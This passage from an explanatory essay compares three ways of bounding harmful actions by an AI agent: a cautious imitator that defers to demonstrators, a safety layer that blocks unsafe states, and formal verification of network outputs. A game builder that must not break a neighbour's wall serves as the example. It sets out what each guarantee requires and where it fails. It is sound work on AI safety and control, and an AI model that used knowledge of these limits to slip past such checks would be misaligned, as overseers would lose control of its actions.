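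A proof about single pictures also covers only single decisions. If a developer proved that the probability of striking a neighbor's wall was below one in a billion for every picture in the region, a builder taking 72,000 actions an hour would have at most about a 1 in 14,000 chance of striking one in an hour. That bound holds only while the pictures the builder sees stay in the region. Proving that they will requires a model of how the game responds to the builder's actions, and the safety layer needs the same kind of knowledge.

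### What the developer has to specify

| Method | What the developer must supply | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious imitator | A set of models that includes the true demonstrator, their starting weights, α, and a demonstrator who answers | Acts the demonstrator would never do, except for a small chance of dropping the true model |
| Safety layer | A definition of unsafe states, the current state, how the world moves, limits on what others can do, and fallback maneuvers | Every situation up to the end of the period, if the agent starts with a safe plan |
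| Formal verification | A region of inputs and a forbidden output | Every input in that region, for one decision at a time |

For the builder, a definition of an unsafe action is the easiest of these to supply, because the game already records who owns each block, while a set of models that includes the true demonstrator is the hardest, because it requires an exact model of a person. But only the cautious imitator would also guard against harmful acts that nobody thought to name, as long as the demonstrators would never commit them.

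None of the calculations uses a human-likeness score. The cautious imitator is guaranteed to resemble people in some respects, but only because it keeps the true model among its candidates and asks for help, and a high score on recorded play doesn't establish that the true model is among them. The safety layer prevents collisions however badly the network imitates people, and a verifier checks the network's weights without using data on human behavior. If a developer raised the builder's agreement with people from 95 to 99 percent, the server would still have to block the same attempts to break a neighbor's wall.
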